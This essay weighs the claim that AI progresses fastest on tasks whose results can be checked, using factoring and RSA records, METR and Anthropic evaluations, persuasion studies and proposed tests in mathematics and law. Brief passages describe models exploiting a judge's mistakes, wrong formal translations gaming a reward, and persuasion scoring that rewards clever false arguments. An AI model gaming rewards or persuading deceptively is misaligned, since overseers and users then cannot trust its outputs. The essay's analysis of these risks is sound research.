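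| Necessity | Without a check, AI can't get far beyond its human examples | Silver and Sutton, very nearly, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* | AI far surpassing the best people at something that no check scored in training |

Sutton's Verification Principle is a stricter relative of necessity, since it requires the system to do the checking itself.

Proportionality implies ordering if developers start on two tasks at the same time and put the same effort into each, but ordering doesn't imply proportionality. If one task were twice as checkable as another, strict proportionality would make it twice as easy to train AI on, while ordering would be true even if AI mastered it only a week earlier.

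Sufficiency is only about tasks that have a good check. It would still be true if AI wrote great novels long before it proved a hard theorem, so it doesn't imply ordering. Necessity does imply a limited kind of ordering, because the first tasks on which AI goes far beyond people would have to be checkable. It allows any order below that level, and it doesn't imply that a check is enough. Someone who accepts both sufficiency and necessity must make the bold forecast that AI will eventually solve every checkable task that has a solution and will never get far past people at anything else.

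### Factoring large numbers

Keles published a version of the sufficiency claim in March 2025 and later argued against it. His counterexample is factoring a large number into primes. A computer can confirm the factors of a 270-digit number almost instantly and without error, but models don't learn to factor such numbers.

Keles's explanation is that a wrong answer gives no information about how wrong it is. A chess program can compare two games and learn which moves did better, but a number that fails to divide the target gives no hint about where to look next. So he changed his slogan from verifiability to verifiable *progress*. A model could still carry out a known factoring method step by step, but Keles doesn't count that, because the model wouldn't have discovered any pattern through practice.

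He is wrong, though, that nobody has found anything essentially better than trying one divisor after another. For large numbers, the best known method on ordinary computers is the number field sieve. The usual estimate of its work for a number n is

exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

where ln is the natural logarithm. For an 896-bit number (270 digits), this comes to roughly 10^25 steps, while trial division could need about 10^135. The estimate ignores some factors, so it is more useful for comparing sizes than for predicting running times.

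The sieve also makes visible progress. It collects a very large number of arithmetic relations, each easy to check, and combines them once it has enough. Someone running it can see when they have half the relations they need. Guessing divisors gives no such sign of progress, because a guess that is close to a divisor reveals nothing about where the divisor is. Whether a task offers partial credit can therefore depend on the method as well as the task.

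Wei's sentence covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so a defender can answer that fast factoring isn't possible. That may be true, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P differs from NP, because factoring would be fast in the theorists' sense if the two were equal. "Possible" also depends on the hardware, since a large enough quantum computer could factor quickly with a known method, but nobody has built one. The defence works for now, but it makes sufficiency hard to refute, because a defender can say that an unsolved task isn't possible to solve.

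### The RSA records

In September 2026, people using AI agents twice broke the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number. The company RSA published these numbers, each the product of two large primes, to test how safe its encryption was. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with the agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude.

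The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used otherwise idle machines. They didn't find a new algorithm. By the formula above, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as an 829-bit one, which faster code and more chips can handle. A 1,024-bit number would take about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit one, and Weis said many organisations with data centres full of such chips could now break keys of that size. But a 2,048-bit key, a common size today, would take about 35 billion times as much work as the September record.

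The agents succeeded at a related task, speeding up a factoring program. Partial progress is measurable in this task, unlike in guessing factors, because anyone can time the program on smaller numbers and see whether a change helped.

Factoring is therefore a good counterexample to the idea that being able to check answers is enough for AI to learn by practice, but a weaker one to the claim that AI will *eventually* solve the problem. AI found surprising new algorithms for linear programming and for logical formulas that same autumn, and it might find one for factoring too, if one exists.

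### Does checkability have a unit?

Proportionality requires a measure of how checkable a task is, and the obvious measures give conflicting results. One is the ratio of the effort of solving to the effort of checking. Zeng, He and colleagues counted a model's searches and found a ratio of about 4.2 for BrowseComp and 1.5 for GAIA. BrowseComp is harder than GAIA, although its higher ratio implies that it should be easier.

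The time a check takes doesn't predict progress any better. A computer can confirm a factorisation much faster than it can run the tests for a large program, yet models have learned much more about programming than about factoring. The accuracy of the check doesn't explain the difference either, because multiplying the factors is a perfect check and software tests are imperfect.

One could instead measure how much a model learns from each check. With right-or-wrong scores, the variance within a large group of attempts is p(1 − p), where p is the model's pass rate. The variance is 0.25 when half the attempts pass and about 0.01 when one in a hundred does, so the same perfect check gives about 25 times as much variation to learn from on the easier problem. But this measure already depends on how hard the task is for a particular model, so saying that tasks with higher values are easier to train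 on would be nearly circular.

A more modest version of the claim holds up, namely that training should get easier if developers improve the check and keep the model and the task the same. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues came close to testing this on one competition problem, where a model learned far more from credit for intermediate results than from a reward for the final answer alone. The richer check also supplied some knowledge of the solution, so finer scoring by itself probably helps less than the experiment suggests.

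Comparisons between tasks give much less support to the claim that progress is proportional to checkability. AlphaProof was far better at number theory than at combinatorics, although Lean checks proofs in both equally well. Checkability is one of several causes of progress, along with data, money and what Karpathy calls "labs care", and nobody has measured how much it contributes.

### One curve or two?

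We can test whether AI progresses faster on checkable tasks without a unit of progress, by comparing pairs of tasks that are otherwise similar. Anthropic and the philosopher Toby Ord disagree about whether such pairs differ much.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), according to Fortune (2026). They write that every capability the company can measure has "so far followed the same curve", including ones that feel "squishier", such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Ord replied that tasks whose results can't be checked follow a lower curve.

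Anthropic's main figure is that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks the company's staff gave it in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model counted a session as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections, so the scoring could miss mistakes the user hadn't noticed.

"Open-ended" here means that the task has no clear specification and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Such a task may still be easy to check. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the one responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed that a change fixed it. Although nobody could have written down the steps in advance, anyone could check the fix by seeing whether the jobs still crashed. Karpathy would expect success at this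 kind of work, so it is little evidence about tasks whose results can't be checked.

Another of Anthropic's tests is more relevant to the disagreement. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better step. The best model of November 2025 was judged better 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 was judged better 64% of the time.

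This is evidence of better judgement, but it isn't strong. The improvement is about 17 of the 129 moments, and each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points. Anthropic also picked moments when the person had chosen badly, as it acknowledges, so 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers.

By comparison, Anthropic uses one task with a fixed automatic score. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

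Nobody can compare that directly with a 13-point gain in choosing the next step, so "the same curve" can only mean that both measures are rising quickly. Anthropic's statement also covers only what the company can measure, which leaves out the tasks with the weakest checks. The company reports that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose.

"Lower" can also mean either a fixed lag or a growing one. Suppose the checkable tasks AI can do are 33 times as long as the uncheckable ones, and both lengths double every 3.6 months. The uncheckable tasks then stay about 18 months behind. If their length doubles only every 7.2 months, the ratio grows from 33 to more than 100 in the next year. Anthropic could be right about the shape of the curve and Ord about its height in the first case, but not in the second.

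### METR's harder tasks

METR's November 2026 report is the best available comparison because it includes work with and without an automatic score in a single field, AI research. For the report, METR took the tasks it uses to measure time horizons (the length of task a model completes half the time) and added much longer ones, and some that require judgement.

Kinniment and colleagues report that the best public models now reach 27 hours of human work on tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. At coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a description of the longest tasks as a work week, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days.

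METR also asked models to design an evaluation, a test of what AI systems can do, that its own researchers could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. The two verdicts are slightly at odds, but together they indicate that models have improved at this task and are still not good at it.

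In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments in September, when it tested Opus 5.5 before release. Those tests also included a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, so Opus 5.5 faced both a task that can be scored by time and one that depends on human ratings.

| | Automatic score | Human judgement |
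|---|---|---|
| Typical task | Make a program run faster | Design a useful evaluation |
| How METR scores it | Tests and measurements | Staff opinion |
| Models compared with people | Usually equal or better | Worse at scoring arguments, and no usable evaluation designs |
| Trend | Length doubles every 3.6 months | Improving, but nobody can say how fast |

This supports ordering better than a comparison of coding with novels does. AI companies want good evaluations as well as fast code, so money and attention probably explain less of the gap. But difficulty might explain a lot of it, because designing an evaluation good enough for METR to adopt is hard for people too. The comparison would be fairer if METR had published how many designs by human researchers met the same standard. Models also have much more published code to learn from than published advice on designing evaluations.

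The trends are harder to compare than the levels. Faisal notes that METR has few judgement tasks and that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to see how much uncertainty in the human times matters. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error of that size, a horizon measured at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. So METR has a good idea of how fast models are improving on checkable tasks and a rougher idea of how capable they are now, but it doesn't have a good idea of either for tasks that depend on judgement.

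Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress clearly accelerated on several measures of AI ability around the time that reasoning models such as o1 came out in 2024. But most of the suitable benchmarks cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to verify.

### The gap at work

OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the office tasks its employees assign than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set.

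In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the difference using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Faisal reports that Naam's estimates for real work are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. For the same models, estimates based on METR's chart are roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks needing tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, which favours clear-cut work.

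The size of this gap depends heavily on the success rate used. Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. METR's figure is 27 hours at a 50% success rate, so the gap is roughly nine times, not 33. The comparison is loose because the models may differ, but it suggests that many failures at work have little to do with the length of the task. A short job can fail because the instructions were unclear or the agent lacked access to something.

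Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This favours the second reading of "lower", that the gap widens over time. But researchers give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, so the figure could grow slowly even if the agents were improving fast.

Besides being harder to check, real tasks are messier, depend more on other people and need knowledge of the company. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. The second finding is better evidence for ordering because, when METR's staff reviewed code that had passed every test, they were applying a different standard to the same work.

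The ordering has exceptions even within programming. For example, OpenAI's agents failed more often at complex inference code than at checks on training runs. When two tasks aren't alike, their difficulty can easily matter more than how checkable they are.

### Improving without a check

If the necessity version of the claim is true, AI should stall near human level wherever its work can't be checked. Models have at least three ways to improve at such work, and whether this version holds up depends on how far each can take them.

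Imitation can make a model somewhat more accurate than the people it copies. Suppose that 11 doctors each get 70% of diagnoses right and make their mistakes independently. The majority's answer is right about 92% of the time, so a model that learned to give the most common answer would beat every doctor it learned from. Nobody needs to score the model's answers for this to work. But the model can't correct a mistake that most of the doctors share, or find a treatment that none of them has thought of.

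Amodei expects AI to master hard-to-verify work through transfer, the improvement that training on some tasks brings to others. Anthropic offers some loosely related examples of tasks that models once failed at and later did well: explaining why a joke is funny, working out what another person believes, and solving riddles about language. These improvements are evidence that AI can advance without an obvious automatic check. They don't show how much of the progress came from practice on mathematics and code, because the later models had also read more text and learned from more human feedback. Explaining a joke as well as a person does also doesn't require going beyond human examples.

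The better scores for choosing a next step might also come from transfer. But Anthropic's method could also be used to check research judgement. After a session ends, a judge who knows the outcome can score a choice that nobody could score when it was made. A company with records of thousands of sessions could use those scores in training. Some work that now looks uncheckable is only slow to check, and old records remove the wait because they already show the outcome.

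A model judge can also supply scores where no fixed rule can. If a model recognises a good paragraph more reliably than it writes one, training it on its own judgements can improve its writing. The gains should run out when it writes as well as it judges, and further training may then teach it to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Model judges are already useful in programming. Anthropic has a Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code. In a test on past incidents on the company's website, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible before release. People had missed all of those bugs, so the reviewer can catch some that people don't.

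Whether this counts against the necessity claim depends on whether a model judge qualifies as a check. If a check is any procedure for judging a solution, a model judge qualifies, and the claim rules out very little because developers can use a model to judge almost anything. If only a reliable outside test qualifies, the claim is much easier to prove wrong.

### Persuasion as a test case

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The claim seems to predict that AI would lag at persuasion, because persuasion depends on tone, timing and a sense of what the other person cares about, and no answer key lists the right thing to say.

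Persuasion can be checked fairly well, so this is not a clear counterexample to the claim that fast progress requires a check. Researchers can ask people for their opinion before and after a conversation and measure the change. Donations are even easier to measure, and people are less likely to donate just to be polite than to report a changed opinion. Persuasion also meets these criteria from Wei's list: people can agree on the aim, results arrive within minutes, researchers can run many conversations at once, and a larger change scores higher.

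Measuring how far a conversation shifts people's opinions is a noisy check, because people change their answers for many reasons. It would also take about 880,000 hours of people's time to run as many ten-minute conversations as R1-Zero made attempts. A chatbot with many millions of users could collect that much conversation quickly, but measuring how far it had shifted their opinions without telling them would be hard to defend.

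A check can exist without developers having trained on it. GPT-2's translations were easy to score on a set of test sentences, but it had learned to translate without those scores. If the systems in the persuasion study had practised on measured opinion change, the result would support sufficiency. If they hadn't, it would suggest that, contrary to the necessity claim, imitation, transfer and ordinary feedback can take a model past the best people.

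Even the second case is unclear, because companies train chatbots partly on which of two answers people prefer, and people presumably prefer answers that convince them. A model could have had a lot of practice at something close to persuasion without anyone intending it.

Persuasion also shows how much depends on what the check measures. If success is measured by opinion change, a true argument and a clever false one get the same score when they change people's opinions equally. An AI that is better than experts at changing minds about a tax policy may not be any good at judging whether the policy is wise, which nobody has a quick way to check.

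| Version | Best evidence for it | Best evidence against it | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | AI proofs of long-open problems such as the Riemann hypothesis | Factoring, which has a perfect check but no fast method that AI or anyone else has found for ordinary computers | Open, because nobody knows whether fast factoring is possible |
| Proportionality | Partial credit raised success on one problem to 92.2%, compared with 10.2% for a right-or-wrong score | AlphaProof's very uneven results in fields that Lean checks equally well | Plausible for a better check on the same task, but poor as a comparison between tasks |
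| Ordering | METR's models match or beat people at optimisation but have yet to design an evaluation it can use | OpenAI's agents fail at most complex inference code, which looks easy to check | The best supported of the four as a tendency, though the size and growth of the gap are unknown |
| Necessity | AlphaGo Zero went far beyond a similar network trained to copy experts | AI persuades better than human experts, possibly without practising on measured persuasion | Doubtful as a strict rule, but still plausible for work with no good measure of success |

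## Can the claim be tested?

Evidence supports the verifiability claim only if a different result would have counted against it. Mossel's *The Refutability Gap* applies this requirement, which the philosopher Karl Popper made famous, to reports that language models can derive new science. It argues that these reports fail the requirement, partly because outsiders can't search the training data to see whether a finding is new. The verifiability claim also fails it if supporters can wait until they see the results to decide which tasks were solvable or checkable.

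### Solvable, in hindsight

A supporter of Wei's law can excuse any failure by saying that the task wasn't "possible to solve", as with factoring. Wei's prediction about the next few years has a deadline, but it covers only "solvable" problems, so supporters will be able to use the same excuse in 2028.

Sometimes a proof justifies the excuse. For example, comparing areas shows that Wei's eleven hexagons cannot fit into a hexagon of side 3.3. But there is no such proof for most unsolved problems.

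Keles was entitled to narrow his claim to verifiable progress, because the new version still rules something out. It predicts that AI will learn little from practicing tasks like factoring. But he adds that this assumes the model won't find a pattern people have missed, so if a model did learn to factor large numbers, he could say there had been a pattern all along.

### Checkable, in hindsight

People can also stretch the word "verifiable" to cover any success, since developers can use AI judges to score almost anything. If a model started writing excellent short stories, someone who had called fiction hard to check could say that a panel of AI judges had counted as a check all along.

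Measuring how good the judges are is more useful than arguing about whether they count. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested an AI judge of agents that operate computers. The judge agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other. It almost never accepted failed work, whereas two earlier judges accepted at least 22% and 45% of it. A panel that marks short stories could be tested the same way, and might do well or badly.

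Such a test has to count both the correct solutions that a check rejects and the wrong ones that it accepts. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system that writes checks for agents' tasks, found that generated checks on the benchmark Terminal-Bench mostly went wrong by rejecting correct solutions, while the official checks more often accepted wrong ones.

### Benchmarks picked for easy marking

Wei supports his law by saying that most benchmarks proposed in AI are easy to verify and have so far been solved. He adds that benchmarks without the first four of his five properties would struggle to become popular. That weakens his evidence, because researchers had mostly left the tasks that could have contradicted him out of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) lists easy grading among the usual features of a reasoning benchmark.

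Suppose researchers had published 100 benchmarks, 95 of them easy to check, and AI had solved 80% of each kind. It would have solved 76 easy-to-check benchmarks and 4 hard-to-check ones. So 95% of the solved benchmarks would be easy to check, even though ease of checking had made no difference. Wei would need to show that AI has solved a larger *share* of the easy-to-check benchmarks than of the hard-to-check ones, and he gives no figure for the hard-to-check ones.

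Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) come closer to making that comparison in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They studied 60 text benchmarks, of which 28 had closed-ended answers, such as multiple choice, and 31 had open-ended ones. They counted a benchmark as saturated when it could no longer reliably separate the top five models, and found that 29 of the 60 were highly saturated. They had expected closed-ended benchmarks to saturate faster, but the format had little effect.

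This is only mild evidence against Wei. The two groups of benchmarks differed in age, which also affects saturation. An open-ended task, such as writing a program, can be easy to check. A benchmark can also be saturated without being solved, because the top models may be tied at a low score.

In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) found that the best scores were nearly perfect on highly saturated mathematics benchmarks. On most writing benchmarks, the best scores were well below the maximum, although the top models were already bunched together. The marking may explain this apparent support for the verifiability claim, because even a superb writer will lose marks if graders disagree about what makes a good story. Any fair test of the claim must therefore account for the possibility that a poor check makes AI look worse at a task than it is.

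### The same charge against Darwin

Critics have long said that "survival of the fittest" is a tautology. If the fittest are whichever animals survive, the phrase means only that the survivors survive.

The standard reply is that biologists can measure fitness without waiting to see which organisms survive. On a tree blackened by soot, birds find a pale moth more easily than a dark one. A biologist can measure the contrast between moth and bark and predict that dark moths will become more common, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong.

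Supporters of the verifiability claim can give the same reply if they can measure how checkable a task is without looking at how well AI does it. The time and cost of a check are fairly easy to measure. Its accuracy is harder to measure, and several studies have approached this by using language models as checkers.

### Are good solvers good checkers?

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, including Sudoku, logic problems, school mathematics, matrix multiplication and questions of fact. Models solved the problems and also judged solutions, both their own and those of other models. To measure how much the judging helped, they defined

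verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

where precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose a solver gets 40 of 100 answers right, and the checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so its precision is about 67% and the gain is 27 percentage points. This is the most that accuracy could improve if the solver kept trying until the checker accepted an answer.

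A checker's accuracy can be more misleading than its gain. If a solver is right 90% of the time, a checker that accepts all its answers is also right 90% of the time, but its gain is zero.

Across the benchmarks, models were much better at checking the tasks they were better at solving. If researchers measured checkability by how accurately models check, they would therefore rate the tasks AI already does well as the checkable ones, and the verifiability claim would look true even if checking had no effect on progress.

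Verifier gain avoids part of this problem. When models judged their own answers, the gain was essentially unrelated to how well they solved the task, but when they judged answers from other model families, it was larger on tasks that models solved well. As most people would expect, gains were larger in mathematics, Sudoku and logic than on questions of fact or specialist knowledge.

The measure has other limits. A solver that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points, so the gain must shrink as AI masters a task. Newer models also check their work without being asked. Lu and colleagues found signs of this in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for two older families. A further check by the same model added little. Matrix multiplication was among the tasks with small gains, although a short program can check a product quickly. Verifier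 gain measures how well a particular model checks, which may be far worse than the best check available.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had earlier measured how much a model's accuracy rises when it uses its own judgements to filter 128 answers to each question. On questions of fact, the largest Qwen-2 model was right 41% of the time, and filtering changed this by less than one percentage point. If a model doesn't know who won an election, it can't tell whether its answer is right.

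On four-by-four Sudoku, filtering raised the largest model's accuracy from about 9% to 26%. A model with 7 billion parameters gained nothing, because it couldn't reliably check even a finished grid. A computer program can check Sudoku equally easily whichever model solves it, so the gap that Song and colleagues measured depends on the model as well as the task. The gap still differs from solving ability, since they found no positive correlation between the gap and accuracy.

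### What would a checker need to know?

Majumdar sorts tasks without testing any model as a checker. He asks how much of the uncertainty about the right output someone could remove by knowing more. If X is the prompt and Y the desired output, he defines a reliability ceiling

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X; Y) is how much of it the prompt removes. The rest has two parts:

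1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u

Further information could remove δ_r, but nothing could remove δ_u, because it depends on taste or other judgements with no fixed answer. Suppose a request for advertising copy starts with 10 bits of uncertainty. The prompt removes 6, the client's style guide would remove another 3, and the last bit is a matter of taste. Then R* is 0.6, δ_r is 0.3 and δ_u is 0.1.

| Majumdar's class | What is missing | Examples |
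|---|---|---|
| Fully verifiable | Nothing | Formal proofs, arithmetic |
| Ideally verifiable | Facts that someone could supply | Medical diagnosis, code with a vague specification |
| Unverifiable | A fixed standard | Creative writing, open-ended advice |

This helps separate a diagnosis, which more tests could settle, from a poem, but it doesn't account for time and money. Whether a diet works would presumably count as ideally verifiable, although finding out takes years. Factoring a large number is fully verifiable but still very hard. H(Y) is also hard to measure for ordinary work, so the classes are more useful as questions for human raters than as a score.

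### Forty tasks

A fairer test would first score tasks by how easily AI's work on them can be checked, then wait to see where AI progresses fastest. The tasks should come from a list that was not designed for testing AI, such as O*NET, a large database of the tasks in US occupations.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses a language model to rate nearly all of its 17,951 tasks for how feasible it would be to train AI on them with reinforcement learning. About 44% of the tasks need a body and score zero. The model rated the others from 1 to 10 on eight properties, including how well someone can verify the result.

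Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index differs from older measures. Its correlation with a well-known index of exposure to AI is 0.912 across all occupations, but only 0.379 when both leave out physical tasks. Two other models gave similar ratings. But they haven't yet compared the index with actual automation. The verification rating also gives credit for checks by AI judges, and the model's ratings may reflect which tasks AI is already good at. Measuring how work is actually checked would be slower but more convincing.

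The test could go like this:

1. Draw 40 tasks that people do on a computer and that experts can do but AI can't yet do as well. Since experts can do them, nobody can later excuse a failure by calling the task impossible.
2. Spend up to $5,000 on building the best check for each task. Try it on 200 answers that experts have graded, and record the time and cost per answer and both kinds of error. Publish these scores and never change them.
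3. Every six months, have experts compare AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. AI reaches expert level when they rate its work at least as good in half of the comparisons.
4. Stop after four years. Tasks that AI hasn't mastered tie for last place.

The expert panel is practical even if it is slow and expensive, because it judges only a few hundred pieces of work, whereas a training check may have to judge millions. Using the same kind of panel for every task also keeps a poor training check from lowering AI's measured ability. A cheaper alternative is to measure how much workers use AI for each task. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used a national survey to produce the first indexes of this use for generative AI. But people may use AI for a task because it is quick, even if its work is mediocre.

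Here are four of the forty, with invented figures:

| Task | Time per check | Cost per check | Wrong answers accepted + right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a program that crashes | 10 seconds | $0.01 | 10% |
| Translate a contract | 1 minute | $0.10 | 30% |
| Edit a news report | 2 minutes | $0.20 | 45% |
| Plan an advertising campaign | 3 months | $5,000 | 60% |

Rank the tasks on each of the three scores and average the ranks, so that the most checkable task comes first. Then rank them by the date on which AI reached expert level. If d is the difference between a task's two ranks and there are no ties, the rank correlation is

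ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For 40 tasks, the rank correlation is 1 − Σd²/10,660, where d is the difference between a task's two ranks. It is 1 if the two orders match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. A correlation of 0.5 means the ranks typically differ by about 11 or 12 places.

Differences in data and spending could by themselves produce a correlation between how easily a task can be checked and how fast AI improves at it, so the analysis should control for both, as well as for difficulty. Labs rarely publish what they spend on a task, but the total wages paid for the work could serve as a proxy for spending. The amount of public text about the task could serve as a proxy for data, and the time an expert takes to do it as a proxy for difficulty. The test should report the correlation before and after controlling for spending, since labs may spend more on a task because it is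 easy to check.

For checkability to be much use in forecasting, the true correlation should be at least 0.3 after allowing for the other three factors. That threshold is a choice, and the organisers would have to fix it beforehand. With 40 tasks, a measured correlation of zero or less would then refute the claim, because chance would produce such a result only about 4% of the time if the true figure were 0.3. A result above about 0.33 would be good evidence that checkability matters, and one between zero and 0.33 would be inconclusive.

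Forty tasks aren't enough. If checkability made no difference, the measured correlation would still be above zero half the time, so the test would often fail to refute a false claim. With 160 tasks, the organisers could raise the threshold to 0.16 without increasing the risk that a true claim fails by chance, and a true correlation of zero would give a result below that threshold about 98% of the time. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) had the same problem in its experiments on self-improving agents. It used 20 test tasks, which were too few, and confirming its two main effects would take about 60 tasks for one and 220 for the other.

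Karpathy's statement of November 2025 needs a stricter test because he called verifiability the "most predictive feature" of a task. If checkability had a correlation of 0.4 with early mastery and spending had one of 0.6, AI would still tend to master checkable tasks first, but he would be wrong because spending would be the better predictor.

### Adding a check to mathematics

A correlation can't rule out every other cause. A better test would be to introduce a check in some fields that lacked one and see whether AI then improved faster there than in similar fields without one.

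Mathematics looks like a case where this has already happened. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) lists some results from AI systems that work with Lean. In 2025, a year after AlphaProof's silver-medal result, Harmonic's Aristotle system solved five of the six Olympiad problems with proofs checked in Lean, which is equivalent to gold. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 88.9% of the problems in a standard test set.

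The evidence from Lean is hard to interpret, though. Epoch AI points out that official judges also graded AI solutions at the 2025 Olympiad, using the same criteria as for human contestants. Models writing ordinary prose reached the gold standard too, so Lean gave no obvious advantage at that level. But those models may have practised on problems with answer keys, in which case their work was also checked. And Lean existed for years before AI could make much use of it, so progress can't be compared before and after a single date.

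Mathlib could provide a cleaner test because it covers some areas of mathematics better than others. Researchers could find 20 topics that it lacks and formalise 10 of them, chosen at random. The new Lean proofs would also give models more examples to imitate, so the other 10 topics should get the same amount of new material in ordinary prose. Two years later, mathematicians would grade AI's proofs in all 20 topics.

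Suppose AI's success rate rose from 20% to 50% in the formalised topics and from 20% to 40% in the others. The check would then have added about 10 percentage points, though it would seem to have added 30 if only the formalised topics were measured.

### Formally verified law

Law would be a better place to try this because most legal work has no automatic check. Heydari and Leowald propose to build one. A language model would translate statutes and precedents into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language designed for law. A small separate program, the kernel, would then check the translation for contradictions and gaps, and the results would serve as rewards in training.

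Catala suits statutes because they usually state a general rule and then list exceptions. If no exception applies, the program uses the general rule. If one applies, it uses that one, and if two apply, it reports a conflict. Translating rules into Catala has exposed a bug in the software that France uses to calculate family benefits.

Heydari and Leowald give deadlines in German law as one example. Suppose a letter that arrived on 31 January 2026 started a one-month period. There is no 31 February, so the period would have ended on 28 February. That was a Saturday, so the deadline would have moved to Monday 2 March. Ordinary software can calculate such deadlines once somebody has written down the rules, so the skill AI would have to learn is turning the statute into correct code.

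In training, a translation would earn full reward if it passed the kernel's basic checks and a set of tests drawn from legal commentaries, and partial reward if it passed only the basic checks. In earlier work on French tax law, GPT-4.1 wrote valid Catala code 88.8% of the time, but valid code can still state the wrong rule. Heydari and Leowald admit that the kernel would then confirm a wrong conclusion. Their claim that a model can't game the reward in the relevant sense is too strong, because a wrong translation could happen to pass every test.

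Much of law also depends on judgement. US courts consider five factors when deciding whether Congress may regulate an activity because of its effect on trade between states. One is whether the activity is "economic in nature". The kernel could confirm that an argument covers all five factors in the right order, but not that its reasoning about them is good. Heydari and Leowald reply that precedent gradually settles such questions. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Gonzales v. Raich*, for example, courts have had to treat growing marijuana for one's own medical use as economic. Arguments can be checked against precedents like this, but only in cases similar to those already decided.

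Heydari and Leowald haven't yet compared their design with other legal AI, so researchers could still record predictions before anyone knows the result. Existing checks could be improved. *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that on legal benchmarks with few answer choices, using a trained model to pick the best answer worked little better than taking the most common answer, and sometimes worse.

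Researchers could take 12 areas of law, formalise the rules in six chosen at random, and train a model using those formalised rules to check its answers. Because skills might carry over from these six areas to the others, a second copy of the model would get the same amount of training without the check. A year later, both copies would answer two sets of questions about each area, one that the written rules settle and one that needs judgement.

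If checks speed up learning, the first copy should pull ahead on the rule-based questions, mostly in the six formalised areas. If its lead were larger in each of those six than in any of the other six, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since there are 924 ways to choose six areas from twelve. No lead would be strong evidence against the claim, provided that some of the first copy's early translations had passed the check and others had failed. An equal lead on the questions of judgement would support Amodei's view that skills carry over from checkable work to the rest.
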